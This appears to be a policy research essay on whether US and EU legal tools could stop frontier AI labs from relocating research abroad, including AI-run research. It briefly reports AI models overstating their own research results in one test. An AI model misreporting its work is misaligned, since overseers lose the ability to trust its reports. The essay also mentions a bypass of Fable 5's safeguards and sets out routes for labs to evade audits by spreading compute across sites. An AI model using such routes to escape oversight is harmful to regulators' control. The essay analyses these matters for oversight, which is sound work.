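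The rule applies to advanced AI chips worldwide, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the November changes kept this scope. The rule gives Washington jurisdiction over sales but does not ban them, so if a laboratory moved to Norway, Washington would still have to require licences for sales to it. Chipmakers would then have a strong reason to comply, because they need American software and equipment.

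### People, money and emergency powers

Another rule bars "US persons" from supporting certain activities, such as foreign work on weapons of mass destruction, even when no American product is involved. The term covers citizens, permanent residents and anyone in the United States. In October 2022 the government extended the rule to advanced chip production in China, and some American staff at Chinese chipmakers had to stop work.

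The US-person rule comes closest to following a researcher abroad, but it currently wouldn't stop an American from training a commercial model in London. To stop that, officials would have to connect the research to an activity the rule covers, or Congress would have to add AI research to the list of covered activities. The rule would also miss many of the people most likely to leave. For example, an Indian engineer on a work visa in California would stop being a US person after moving to London.

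Congress could solve part of this problem by applying the ban to Americans and American companies everywhere. It would have to state this clearly in the statute, because courts otherwise presume that a law applies only inside the country.

The president can also use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). After declaring an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad, the president can freeze property or block transactions in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. A company that moves abroad has to deal with foreign banks, landlords and suppliers, so an order blocking those transactions could stop the move without restricting chips. Such an order would also affect foreign banks, which depend on access to the dollar, as FATCA showed.

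Outbound investment rules restrict American investment in foreign companies. The Treasury's current rules, which also rest on emergency powers, ban investment in Chinese companies that develop models trained with more than 10^25 operations. They show that a government can tie a financial rule to the size of a training run, but they still allow an American fund to back a new laboratory in London.

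| Tool | What triggers it | What it can stop | Weakness if a laboratory moves to an ally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | Chips leave for a listed country, user or purpose | A company moving its own servers | Most close allies are not listed |
| Foreign direct product rule | A foreign-made chip depends on American technology | Replacement chips from Taiwan | Officials must also require a licence |
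| US-persons rule | An American supports a listed activity | Citizens doing that work anywhere | AI research is not listed, and foreigners can leave |
| Emergency powers | The president declares an emergency over a foreign threat | Payments, contracts and transfers of assets | Courts may reject the emergency or its use |
| Outbound investment rules | An American invests in a covered foreign company | New American funding | The main target is China |

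A president could fix several of these weaknesses within days by listing a country or naming a company. The United States therefore has more power to stop a move than you would expect from its current rules, though the president would have to choose to use it.

### Europe's control over its market

The European Union applies its rules abroad more through its customers than through its suppliers. Its AI Act covers any company that puts an AI model on the European market, wherever the company is based. For example, developers of general-purpose models must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, even if they trained the model in another country. A laboratory that moved from California to Abu Dhabi would face the same EU rules if it kept selling in Europe.

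Research is harder to reach this way because the obligations begin with a sale. A laboratory may use a model only for its own experiments and never offer it to a European customer. The Act exempts scientific models, as well as most research and testing done before a product reaches the market. Even if lawmakers removed those exemptions, regulators could not easily see what a foreign laboratory was doing in its own data centre, whereas they can buy and test a product.

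European rules on cosmetics show how a condition on sales can affect research abroad. Since 2013 the EU has banned the sale of cosmetics tested on animals. Although the ban doesn't make animal testing abroad illegal, the EU's highest court held in 2016 that the ban can cover ingredients tested outside the EU if the company uses the results to prove that its product is safe enough to sell in the EU.

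A similar rule could bar models built with a forbidden research method. It would put pressure on companies that need European customers, but regulators would have to find out how a model was made. A laboratory that can do without those customers could ignore the rule.

### The argument that companies cannot leave

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, makes the fullest case that American controls would stop AI companies from leaving in its essay *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*. The essay considers companies that want to leave for any reason, including strict safety rules.

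The argument is that a company trying to escape American law would have to move its chips, employees, money and intellectual property abroad, because Washington would keep some control over it through anything left behind. Using American cloud providers would also leave the company exposed to American law.

The second premise is that the president can block most of this without Congress. Export controls cover the chips, and emergency powers cover the money and possibly the model weights. People who defied the orders could go to prison.

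Redwood Research argues that a company could not leave secretly, because hundreds or thousands of employees would have to coordinate, and shippers, banks and cloud providers would face penalties for helping. Smugglers often move chips in batches of a few thousand, but a frontier company would need to move millions, most of them from a few large data centres that officials could easily watch.

A company could abandon its American assets, but the essay's fourth premise is that it would then fall behind. It would lose most of its compute, its access to American banks and investors, and its weights and code. Its employees probably wouldn't remember enough for it to catch up with rivals that had stayed. If the company took its weights illegally, a powerful model that appeared without a large training run would reveal this.

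The last premise is that any US administration would stop a frontier laboratory from leaving, even for an allied country. Redwood Research expects this because both parties treat leadership in AI as a matter of national security, and it compares such a departure to the weapons maker Lockheed Martin moving to Canada. It concludes that companies will probably stay for the foreseeable future and can't credibly threaten to leave. It also thinks a president could block a departure more easily than nationalise a company, which would probably need an act of Congress.

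The fourth premise is the strongest, because it holds even if some of the legal powers fail. The American share of chips, the small number of suppliers and the investors' location would still make a sudden move costly. The second premise is less certain for model weights than for chips. IEEPA does not allow the president to block trade in "informational materials", and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that AI models and their outputs arguably qualify.

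The essay is about whole companies. It accepts that individuals could leave with their own money, so it does not rule out a group of researchers starting again abroad. Keeping American companies at home also does not prevent foreign rivals from expanding.

### Could a company get around the controls?

Before the essay appeared, a writer on an internet forum guessed that large American companies could mostly leave and large Chinese ones could not, but admitted to knowing too little law to be confident. The guess is reasonable for ordinary companies such as Medtronic, a medical-device maker that moved its legal home to Ireland in 2015 and kept its main offices in Minnesota. But Medtronic didn't need government permission to replace its main equipment, and it wasn't trying to escape a ban on its work.

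A stronger objection is that a laboratory could rent chips abroad instead of moving its own. If researchers in London log in to a data centre in Norway, no chip crosses a border. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the US Bureau of Industry and Security issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 treating remote use of cloud software as outside export controls. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would change this, but the bill was still pending in June.

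The November 2026 rule restricts remote access in another way, by controlling the chips that go into a foreign data centre. A supplier needs a licence if it knows the data centre will provide a significant amount of compute to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 760 H100s at about 15,800 units each, far fewer than frontier training requires.

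The rule also covers chips already abroad. If their owner later starts providing that much compute to Chinese companies, the change of use needs a licence, even if someone else exported the chips. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports suspicions that Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, had sold such access to Chinese companies.

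None of this applies to an American laboratory that has moved to London. But officials could write a similar rule for such a laboratory, naming the company or the banned research instead of Chinese customers. The rule would work only if data-centre owners knew who their customers were and, if it named the research, what those customers were doing.

A slow departure would be harder to stop than a sudden one. If a laboratory's compute grew 2.5-fold a year, the recent growth rate of quarterly chip sales, its present chips would make up only 16% of the total after two years. By putting half of its new chips abroad, the laboratory would have 42% of its compute there without moving any existing machines. It could also hire new researchers in London rather than San Francisco, without any announcement that would alarm the president.

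Redwood Research expects that even a gradual move abroad would provoke the government. That is plausible if a company openly prepares to leave, but less so if it says it is expanding to serve foreign customers. American companies already build large data centres abroad, often with the government's approval. These data centres would mainly make it easier for the laboratory to leave the United States completely later, since it would remain subject to American law as long as its parent company was American.

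A company could also challenge the order in court. Redwood Research considers the ruling against President Trump's emergency tariffs a poor precedent, because a tariff is a tax and an order blocking a transaction is not. Redwood may be right, but a judge could still find that a company's wish to leave does not amount to a foreign threat. Unless a court suspended the order, the company would have to obey it during the case, and a delay of several months could set the company back badly in a field that moves this fast.

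### The order against Anthropic

The government tested some of these powers in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic had released two models, both versions of the same system. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was for a small group of cybersecurity partners. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws.

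On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it now needs a licence. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), he threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic gave foreign nationals access without one. The restriction applied anywhere in the world, including to foreigners in the United States who were not permanent residents and to Anthropic's own foreign employees.

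Within hours of receiving the letter, Anthropic shut off both models for everyone, including Americans, because it had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. The company complied but objected, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that the bypass was narrow and that other public models could find the same flaws.

On 26 June Lutnick sent a letter allowing a list of organisations to use Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Mayer Brown says the letter also restored access to Mythos for Anthropic's foreign staff. Lutnick withdrew the remaining restrictions on 30 June, after 18 days. By then, Anthropic had trained a new safeguard that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It had also promised the government early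 access to future models and a significant amount of compute for testing and research.

The episode supports Redwood Research's claim that the executive can act quickly. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not need to. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out that such letters had previously dealt with matters like chip sales to particular Chinese companies, so using one to cut off every foreigner was unprecedented.

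But the order restricted access to finished models and did not forbid any research. Anthropic's American staff could have gone on training a successor. If the order had lasted, it might even have encouraged the company's foreign staff to take jobs in other countries, because they couldn't use its best model at work. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein warns that controls on model weights could make it hard to recruit from abroad and shut out researchers who are needed to fix the problems that worry the government.

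### Is answering a prompt an export?

The order's legal basis was doubtful because it treated the use of a model as an export. American law does count some events inside the country as exports. For example, if a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in California, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to that person's home country.

The Harvard Law Review essay argues that answering a prompt is probably not a release, because the user receives text and never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code. In 2016 the Bureau of Industry and Security explained that potential access to technology is not enough to count as a release. The bureau's three opinions on cloud software lead to the same conclusion. If remote access already counted as an export, Congress would also have had little need for the Remote Access Security Act.

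The government's best reply is that users can copy some of a model's abilities by distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The essay's counterargument is an analogy to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from a finished program, but giving that program to a foreigner in the United States is not legally a deemed export.

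Rozenshtein suggests another argument, that some individual answers, such as instructions for a cyberweapon, might qualify as technology, which the regulations define as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. This could justify blocking dangerous answers, but it is a weaker justification for restricting the models as a whole, as the letter did.

Lutnick also relied on a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, although his order applied to Canadians too. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. The government withdrew it a week later.

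This dispute matters less than it might seem for a company trying to move abroad. Rozenshtein considers model weights the clearest case for export controls because they are the technology itself, and a laboratory that relocated would have to take them along. The November rule removed the specific export classification for weights, so officials might need to send another letter to stop a transfer. They could do that the same day if they had warning, but otherwise the company could copy the weights abroad first.

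The dispute matters more for a laboratory that stays in the United States and lets foreign researchers use its models remotely. If a model's reply is not an export, current export law gives the US government little control over what those researchers do with it, including using it to design experiments.

### Smuggling and allies' resistance

Smugglers have gotten large numbers of chips past the controls. *Diversion and resale* (Epoch AI, 2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, which would be about a third of the country's total compute and about as much as xAI had at the time. If the true figure is near the top of the range, 1.6 million, smuggling supplied most of China's AI compute.

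These figures weaken the claim that export controls can keep chips from a determined country, but they are less relevant to a company that moves abroad to escape restrictions. The chips went to many buyers over about two years, while a relocated laboratory would want hundreds of thousands in one place and would need repairs and software support. Investigators would also look at it first. Smuggling is more likely to help Chinese rivals expand than to supply a relocated laboratory.

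Allies can limit American controls politically. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with different terms for different groups of countries. According to Redwood Research, it also required companies to keep at least half of their compute in the United States. That requirement would have directly limited a gradual move abroad.

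The diffusion rule would also have covered some models trained abroad. If a company had used controlled American chips in a foreign data centre to train a type of model the rule listed, the weights would have fallen under American jurisdiction. This is probably the closest the United States has come to an export rule that follows frontier training abroad.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster notes that companies, partners and allies had protested it. Parts of the rule stayed in the regulations until the administration formally repealed most of it in November 2026. Because the rule was never enforced, its history shows how hard such a rule is to sustain, but not how well it would have worked.

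The June order caused new concern abroad. In India, Kohli's *The AI Kill Switch, And Why Sovereign AI Just Became Non-Negotiable* (2026) took it as proof that countries need AI systems of their own. The Austrian proposal to bring Anthropic to Europe came from a similar worry. The French law professor Théodore Christakis was calmer, arguing in *The Anthropic episode* that the order may have reflected a real security concern and was not a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe.

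Even if he is right, allied governments now know that they can lose access overnight. Each order like this gives them a reason to pay for chips, cloud services and models that Washington cannot cut off. Those would take years to build, so the United States could probably use its controls against a fleeing company now, but it would then have less power over the next one.

### Who would enforce a safety rule?

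California has almost none of these tools. It can't license exports, freeze foreign assets or cut off a chip supply, and a laboratory could move its servers to Nevada without permission. Its main power, like Europe's, is over companies that do business there, so Senator Wiener could say that leaving the state would not help them avoid SB 1047. In 2023 the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers were kept in very small pens, even if the farm was in another state. A state may therefore set some conditions on how outsiders make what they sell there, but it would struggle to control research that leads to no sale. If laboratories did leave California because of a state law, that would be weak evidence about whether they could leave the United States.

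The federal government has the tools, but it has wide discretion over whether to use them. Redwood Research expects a president to stop a company from leaving because the country wants to lead in AI. The same ambition could make a president reluctant to enforce a ban on the research. The company might then stay in America and continue the banned research, or get permission to do it at an American-run site in the Gulf. The essay's premise about national ambition is therefore better evidence that companies would stay than that a safety rule would work.

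The Trump administration has sent mixed signals about restricting AI. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools" to limit the spread of models. The government also asked OpenAI to restrict its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Yet Kessler also said he did not think more regulation meant more national security. As of July 2026, his bureau had added no one to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008, though it was asking Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million.

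The administration has also preferred case-by-case action to a general safety law. According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, Amodei had called two days before the June letter for mandatory outside testing of frontier models for several dangers, including automated research that could speed up the others. The president's executive order of 2 June had set up only a voluntary scheme that let companies give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release.

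Congress could leave the president less choice. It could apply a ban to Americans and their companies abroad, require officials to refuse chip licences for the banned research, and pay for enough inspectors to check foreign data centres where the host government allowed it. But it could not make prosecutors bring a case, and a later Congress could repeal the law.

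## Is AI-run research easier to move than a human-staffed laboratory?

A human-staffed laboratory depends on people who know how to choose experiments, write the code and notice when a result is wrong. In AI-run research, copies of a model replace much of that staff. A company can copy a model to another country in minutes, but it needs chips there to run it. Automation therefore makes moving research depend less on moving people and more on having chips abroad.

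### What a company can copy

Suppose an American company wants to send one of its own models to its data centre in Norway. If the model has one trillion parameters (the numbers set during training) and the company stores each in one byte, the file is one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A link that carries 10 gigabits (10 billion bits) a second would send it in 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. At two bytes per parameter, the transfer would take about 27 minutes.

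Training data takes longer to send. At the start of 2025, leading models were trained on about 15 trillion tokens, or short pieces of words, according to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025). At roughly four bytes a token, that is 60 terabytes, which would take about 13 hours to send over the same link; the code is much smaller.

Know-how is the hardest part of a human-staffed laboratory to move, because much of it is in people's heads. AI agents leave a fuller record of their work, since their instructions, code and results all pass through a computer. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log every research job with its code, its data and the agent that started it. The log is meant for auditors, but a company could also send a copy abroad and have new agents continue the work from it.

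The remaining requirement is compute. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 would be just enough to hold the one-terabyte model, and a company could rent that many in dozens of countries. But a research programme needs far more than one running copy. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz 2026), says AI companies use their models with roughly 10,000 times as much compute as outsiders do. A data centre on the scale of Colossus 2 takes 16 months or more to build, over 50,000 times as long as the file transfer.

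### How much AI research does AI do?

Experts at a July 2025 workshop disagreed about how far the automation of AI research would go, according to *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Some saw AI as an ordinary extension of the software researchers already used. A later Anthropic publication, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, estimates that the company's model, Claude, led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people supervised the work.

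The evaluation group METR spent 11 weeks examining AI's effect on Anthropic's progress. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

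Most of this speed-up came from AI helping human researchers. According to Globaia's summary of the assessment, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people. A company that copied its weights to Norway in late 2026 and left its researchers in California would therefore lose much of its ability to do frontier research.

AI is already very good at one part of research, choosing experiments. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) describes a test with eight open-ended problems in AI research. A model designed experiments and drew conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. Each attempt ended when it had used 40 H100-hours (equivalent to one H100 running for 40 hours) or 120 hours had passed. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as the best human attempt on each problem, so it needed about 43%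 as much compute to reach the same score, though the 95% confidence interval for the efficiency ratio is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs also cost about a thirtieth as much as the human experts' runs.

The models did much worse when they had to invent a method. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether models could match a recent human training technique the models had never seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. After experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of chip time, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both also overstated their results. Two newer models did better but still fell short, even though the technique was not new to them.

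The two tests' results are compatible because TasteVal gave the models a problem to work on, while Owen and Bye asked for a new idea that worked. An AI-run laboratory that moved abroad in late 2026 would probably do well at improving known methods but still need people for many of the larger ideas.

That could change before a new data centre opened. Benjamin Todd, another writer whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated from Anthropic's figures that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and nearly fully automate it by the end of the year. Six months of data are a weak basis for such a forecast. But if it is roughly right, a site that a company began building in December 2026 would open in 2028, when the company would need far fewer researchers to use it.

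### Why automation could make research easier to move

Most directly, a company or foreign government that wanted to move AI-run research would have fewer people to persuade. Recent history suggests that a frontier effort needs about 150 to 400 people. According to The Decoder, Anthropic has described a future in which firms of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or more. If 20 people could direct the AI agents and a ban affected 2,000 researchers, a new laboratory could be staffed even if only 1% of them emigrated. Those 20 could also keep a secret more easily than the hundreds or thousands of employees Redwood Research expects a departing company to need.

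Personal ties would also matter less, because agents don't have the visas, partners' careers or unvested shares that can keep human researchers in California. A law on Americans' conduct would cover less of the work if agents at a foreign site made most of the decisions, though the company that deployed the agents would remain an obvious target.

If the ban covered only research, a company could keep serving customers from America and would not have to move all its compute. In an illustration by Dean and Larsen, a company without any limits uses 66% of its compute for research that makes its models more capable and most of the rest for serving customers. On that split, OpenAI would have had to replace about 1.1 million of the 1.7 million H100-equivalents it used at the end of 2025. That is about as much as Colossus 2 provides, but revenue from the customers it still served from America could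 help pay for it.

The new compute would not all have to be in one place either. Unlike the training of one large model, a thousand small experiments can easily run at a thousand separate sites. A company could rent a few hundred chips from each of many cloud providers, and no site would look like a frontier laboratory in satellite images. Dean and Larsen raise a similar concern in their own proposal, where they list the use of outside compute among the ways a company could get round an audit.

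Automating research would also make stolen model weights more valuable to a foreign rival. A laboratory that steals a model today gets a product to study and copy. If the model could do research, the theft would also be a form of rival expansion, because the thief would gain something like a new research staff, limited mainly by how many copies of the model its chips could run.

### Why automation could tie research to large computing sites

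Researchers come up with ideas, and compute tests them. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, represents this with a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

Progress = labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If a human-staffed laboratory moves with all its researchers but only 29% of its compute, it works at 0.29^0.45, or about 57%, of its former speed. If AI systems running on the same chips supply all the labour, labour falls to 29% along with compute, and the laboratory works at 29% of its former speed.

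The table applies the formula to three kinds of move. It assumes that the amount of AI labour is proportional to the compute available.

| Compute after the move | Speed if all human staff move | Speed if 30% of human staff move | Speed if AI supplies all the labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 52% | 100% |
| 29% | 57% | 30% | 29% |
| 10% | 35% | 18% | 10% |

Automation helps most when a company has plenty of chips abroad but few researchers willing to move there. An AI-run laboratory with 29% of its compute would be about as slow as a human-staffed one that had also lost 70% of its people. An AI-run laboratory with 10% of its compute would be much slower than either human-staffed laboratory.

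In the leakage formula, automation could therefore raise m, the share of research that moves, while lowering q, its productivity after the move. If q fell from 0.57 to 0.29, m would have to double for relocation to cause the same amount of leakage.

A low q would not necessarily mean slow research abroad, because q compares the relocated laboratory with an automated one at home. If full automation made a well-equipped laboratory four times as fast as a human-staffed one, a relocated laboratory running at 29% of the automated laboratory's speed would still be 16% faster than the human-staffed one. A ban could prevent most of the acceleration and still leave research abroad moving faster than it does today.

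The table also depends on where the AI workers run. A relocated laboratory would lose less labour if it could legally rent access to a model hosted in the United States and use its own chips only for experiments. A laboratory might also have more AI labour than it could use, because beyond some point extra workers mostly wait for experiments to finish. Losing some of that labour would then do little to slow its research. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that making research staff about five times as fast would only double the overall pace of AI progress.

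Tadepalli uses the formula to question METR's 80% figure. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to give them more compute to test their ideas. If labour and research compute grow by the same factor, then under the formula's exponents labour accounts for 55% of the resulting acceleration and compute for 45%, which would reduce AI's share from 80% to 44%. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but experiments also use compute.

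The calculation assumes that Anthropic could expand its research compute as fast as its AI labour. When chips are scarce, a company may have to take them from training or from customers. It would then probably add fewer chips to research, and more of the credit would belong to AI. But scarcity would be an even bigger problem for a laboratory that had just moved abroad.

Chips may become scarcer as AI systems do more research. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, relays the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's argument that demand from AI could make compute at least ten times as expensive within years. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic has already agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. If prices rose tenfold, a relocated start-up would struggle to outbid companies with large revenues.

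Governments can also check chips more easily than ideas. In September 2026, Anthropic described compute as "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research and a possible means of slowing it (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the current trend points to AI designing its own successor, "given enough compute". If that is right, a government that can find most of the large data centres can find most of the places where fully automated frontier research could quickly move.

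The design of the restriction also matters, because a company that can earn money from its chips at home has less reason to send them abroad than one that must leave them idle. Under Dean and Larsen's proposal, a company might cut its research on new capabilities from 66% to 20% of its compute and use 51% to serve customers. The Washington think tank IFP similarly suggests encouraging companies to shift compute and staff to new applications or safety research once automated research passes a danger threshold.

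### If progress depends less on giant training runs

Large sites are a useful point of control only if progress needs them, and Caputo argued in early 2025 that it might stop needing them. For years, developers improved models mainly by using more compute and data in pretraining, the first and traditionally largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Governments therefore wrote their rules around pretraining. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations.

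Caputo uses "pretraining frontier" for the most capable models that developers can make by expanding pretraining alone. He thought developers might be close to it because good training text was running out. If further pretraining brought little, the leading companies would buy fewer of the chips suited to it, and those chips would become cheaper. More companies could then reach the frontier and compete through better algorithms, and researchers at the leading companies might leave to found their own. Regulators would have to watch many small developers in different countries instead of a few large ones.

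A country that restricted research would be worst off if compute were no longer the scarce input. A laboratory could then move with a few good ideas and a modest number of chips, and rivals abroad would need little more. Export controls would lose much of their force as a result.

The chip market has moved in the opposite direction since then, with leading companies renting more compute and prices rising. Pretraining has kept improving too. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published the history of Anthropic's pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published his company's figures in November. The loss fell over time at both companies, which is evidence against a hard limit, though better algorithms can lower the loss, as can more compute.

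Caputo had also described how the need for compute might return. Models that reason at length use more compute for each answer, and developers can use it to generate new training data. Automated research could also produce "innovation scaling", in which a company buys more chips and gets new ideas at a fairly predictable rate. This could create new demand for large data centres even if pretraining compute became less important.

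Pachocki has proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss. Kaplan points out that this measure doesn't cover reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks such as writing code. If a law restricted only pretraining, a company could pretrain a permitted model at home and send the weights abroad for the rest of its training. The foreign site might need much less equipment, though reinforcement learning can also use a great deal of compute.

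A rule that counts each training run separately could miss AI-run research altogether. If an H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, TasteVal's budget of 40 H100-hours comes to about 6 × 10^19 operations. A company could run about 170,000 experiments of that size before their total reached the EU's threshold for one model. A limit on a company's total research compute would cover these experiments, but only if regulators could see the compute it rented abroad.

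### How much compute would an advance need?

Some published examples of AI-run research are cheap enough to do almost anywhere. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an Anthropic experiment in which nine agents worked for a combined 800 hours and used about $18,000 of compute. That is about $22 per agent-hour, which a start-up could easily pay. The agents closed 97% of a measured performance gap, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week. But the agents had a clear numerical target, which frontier research often lacks at the start.

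Current agents may also be limited more by their ideas than by compute. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), which assesses agents that carry out research projects and write them up, concludes that compute is not their bottleneck. The 15% result in Owen and Bye's test is consistent with this, although a larger budget might have helped.

Suppose an advance takes 10,000 experiments of 40 H100-hours each, or 400,000 H100-hours in total. A rented site with 1,000 H100s could finish them in about 17 days, and a government might never notice. But methods that work in small models can fail in large ones. If the laboratory also had to run 100 tests of one million H100-hours each, those tests would take more than 11 years at the rented site and about four days at a site like Colossus 2.

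Better research judgement could lower both totals. In Sherburn's data, the best models' efficiency in using experimental compute has doubled about every three months since December 2025. If that continued for a year, an experimental programme would need a sixteenth of the compute. The trend may not last that long, and the scores models reached by the end of their budgets doubled only every 14.6 months, with no recent acceleration. The eight problems in the data also involved small experiments, so they don't show whether the gains carry over to large ones.

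Evidence from frontier companies suggests a greater need for compute, but it is incomplete. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year. But Anthropic can keep adding chips, and a relocated laboratory might not be able to.

Researchers could measure the need for compute more directly by giving the same agents different amounts of it. For example, Owen and Bye could repeat their test with ten and a hundred times as much chip time. If the agents then matched the human method, the need for large computing sites would strongly constrain AI-run research. If they stayed near 15%, the agents would lack good ideas, and a laboratory moving abroad would still need to bring the people who have them. Anthropic probably already has better evidence on this, but according to Mowshowitz, it redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks.
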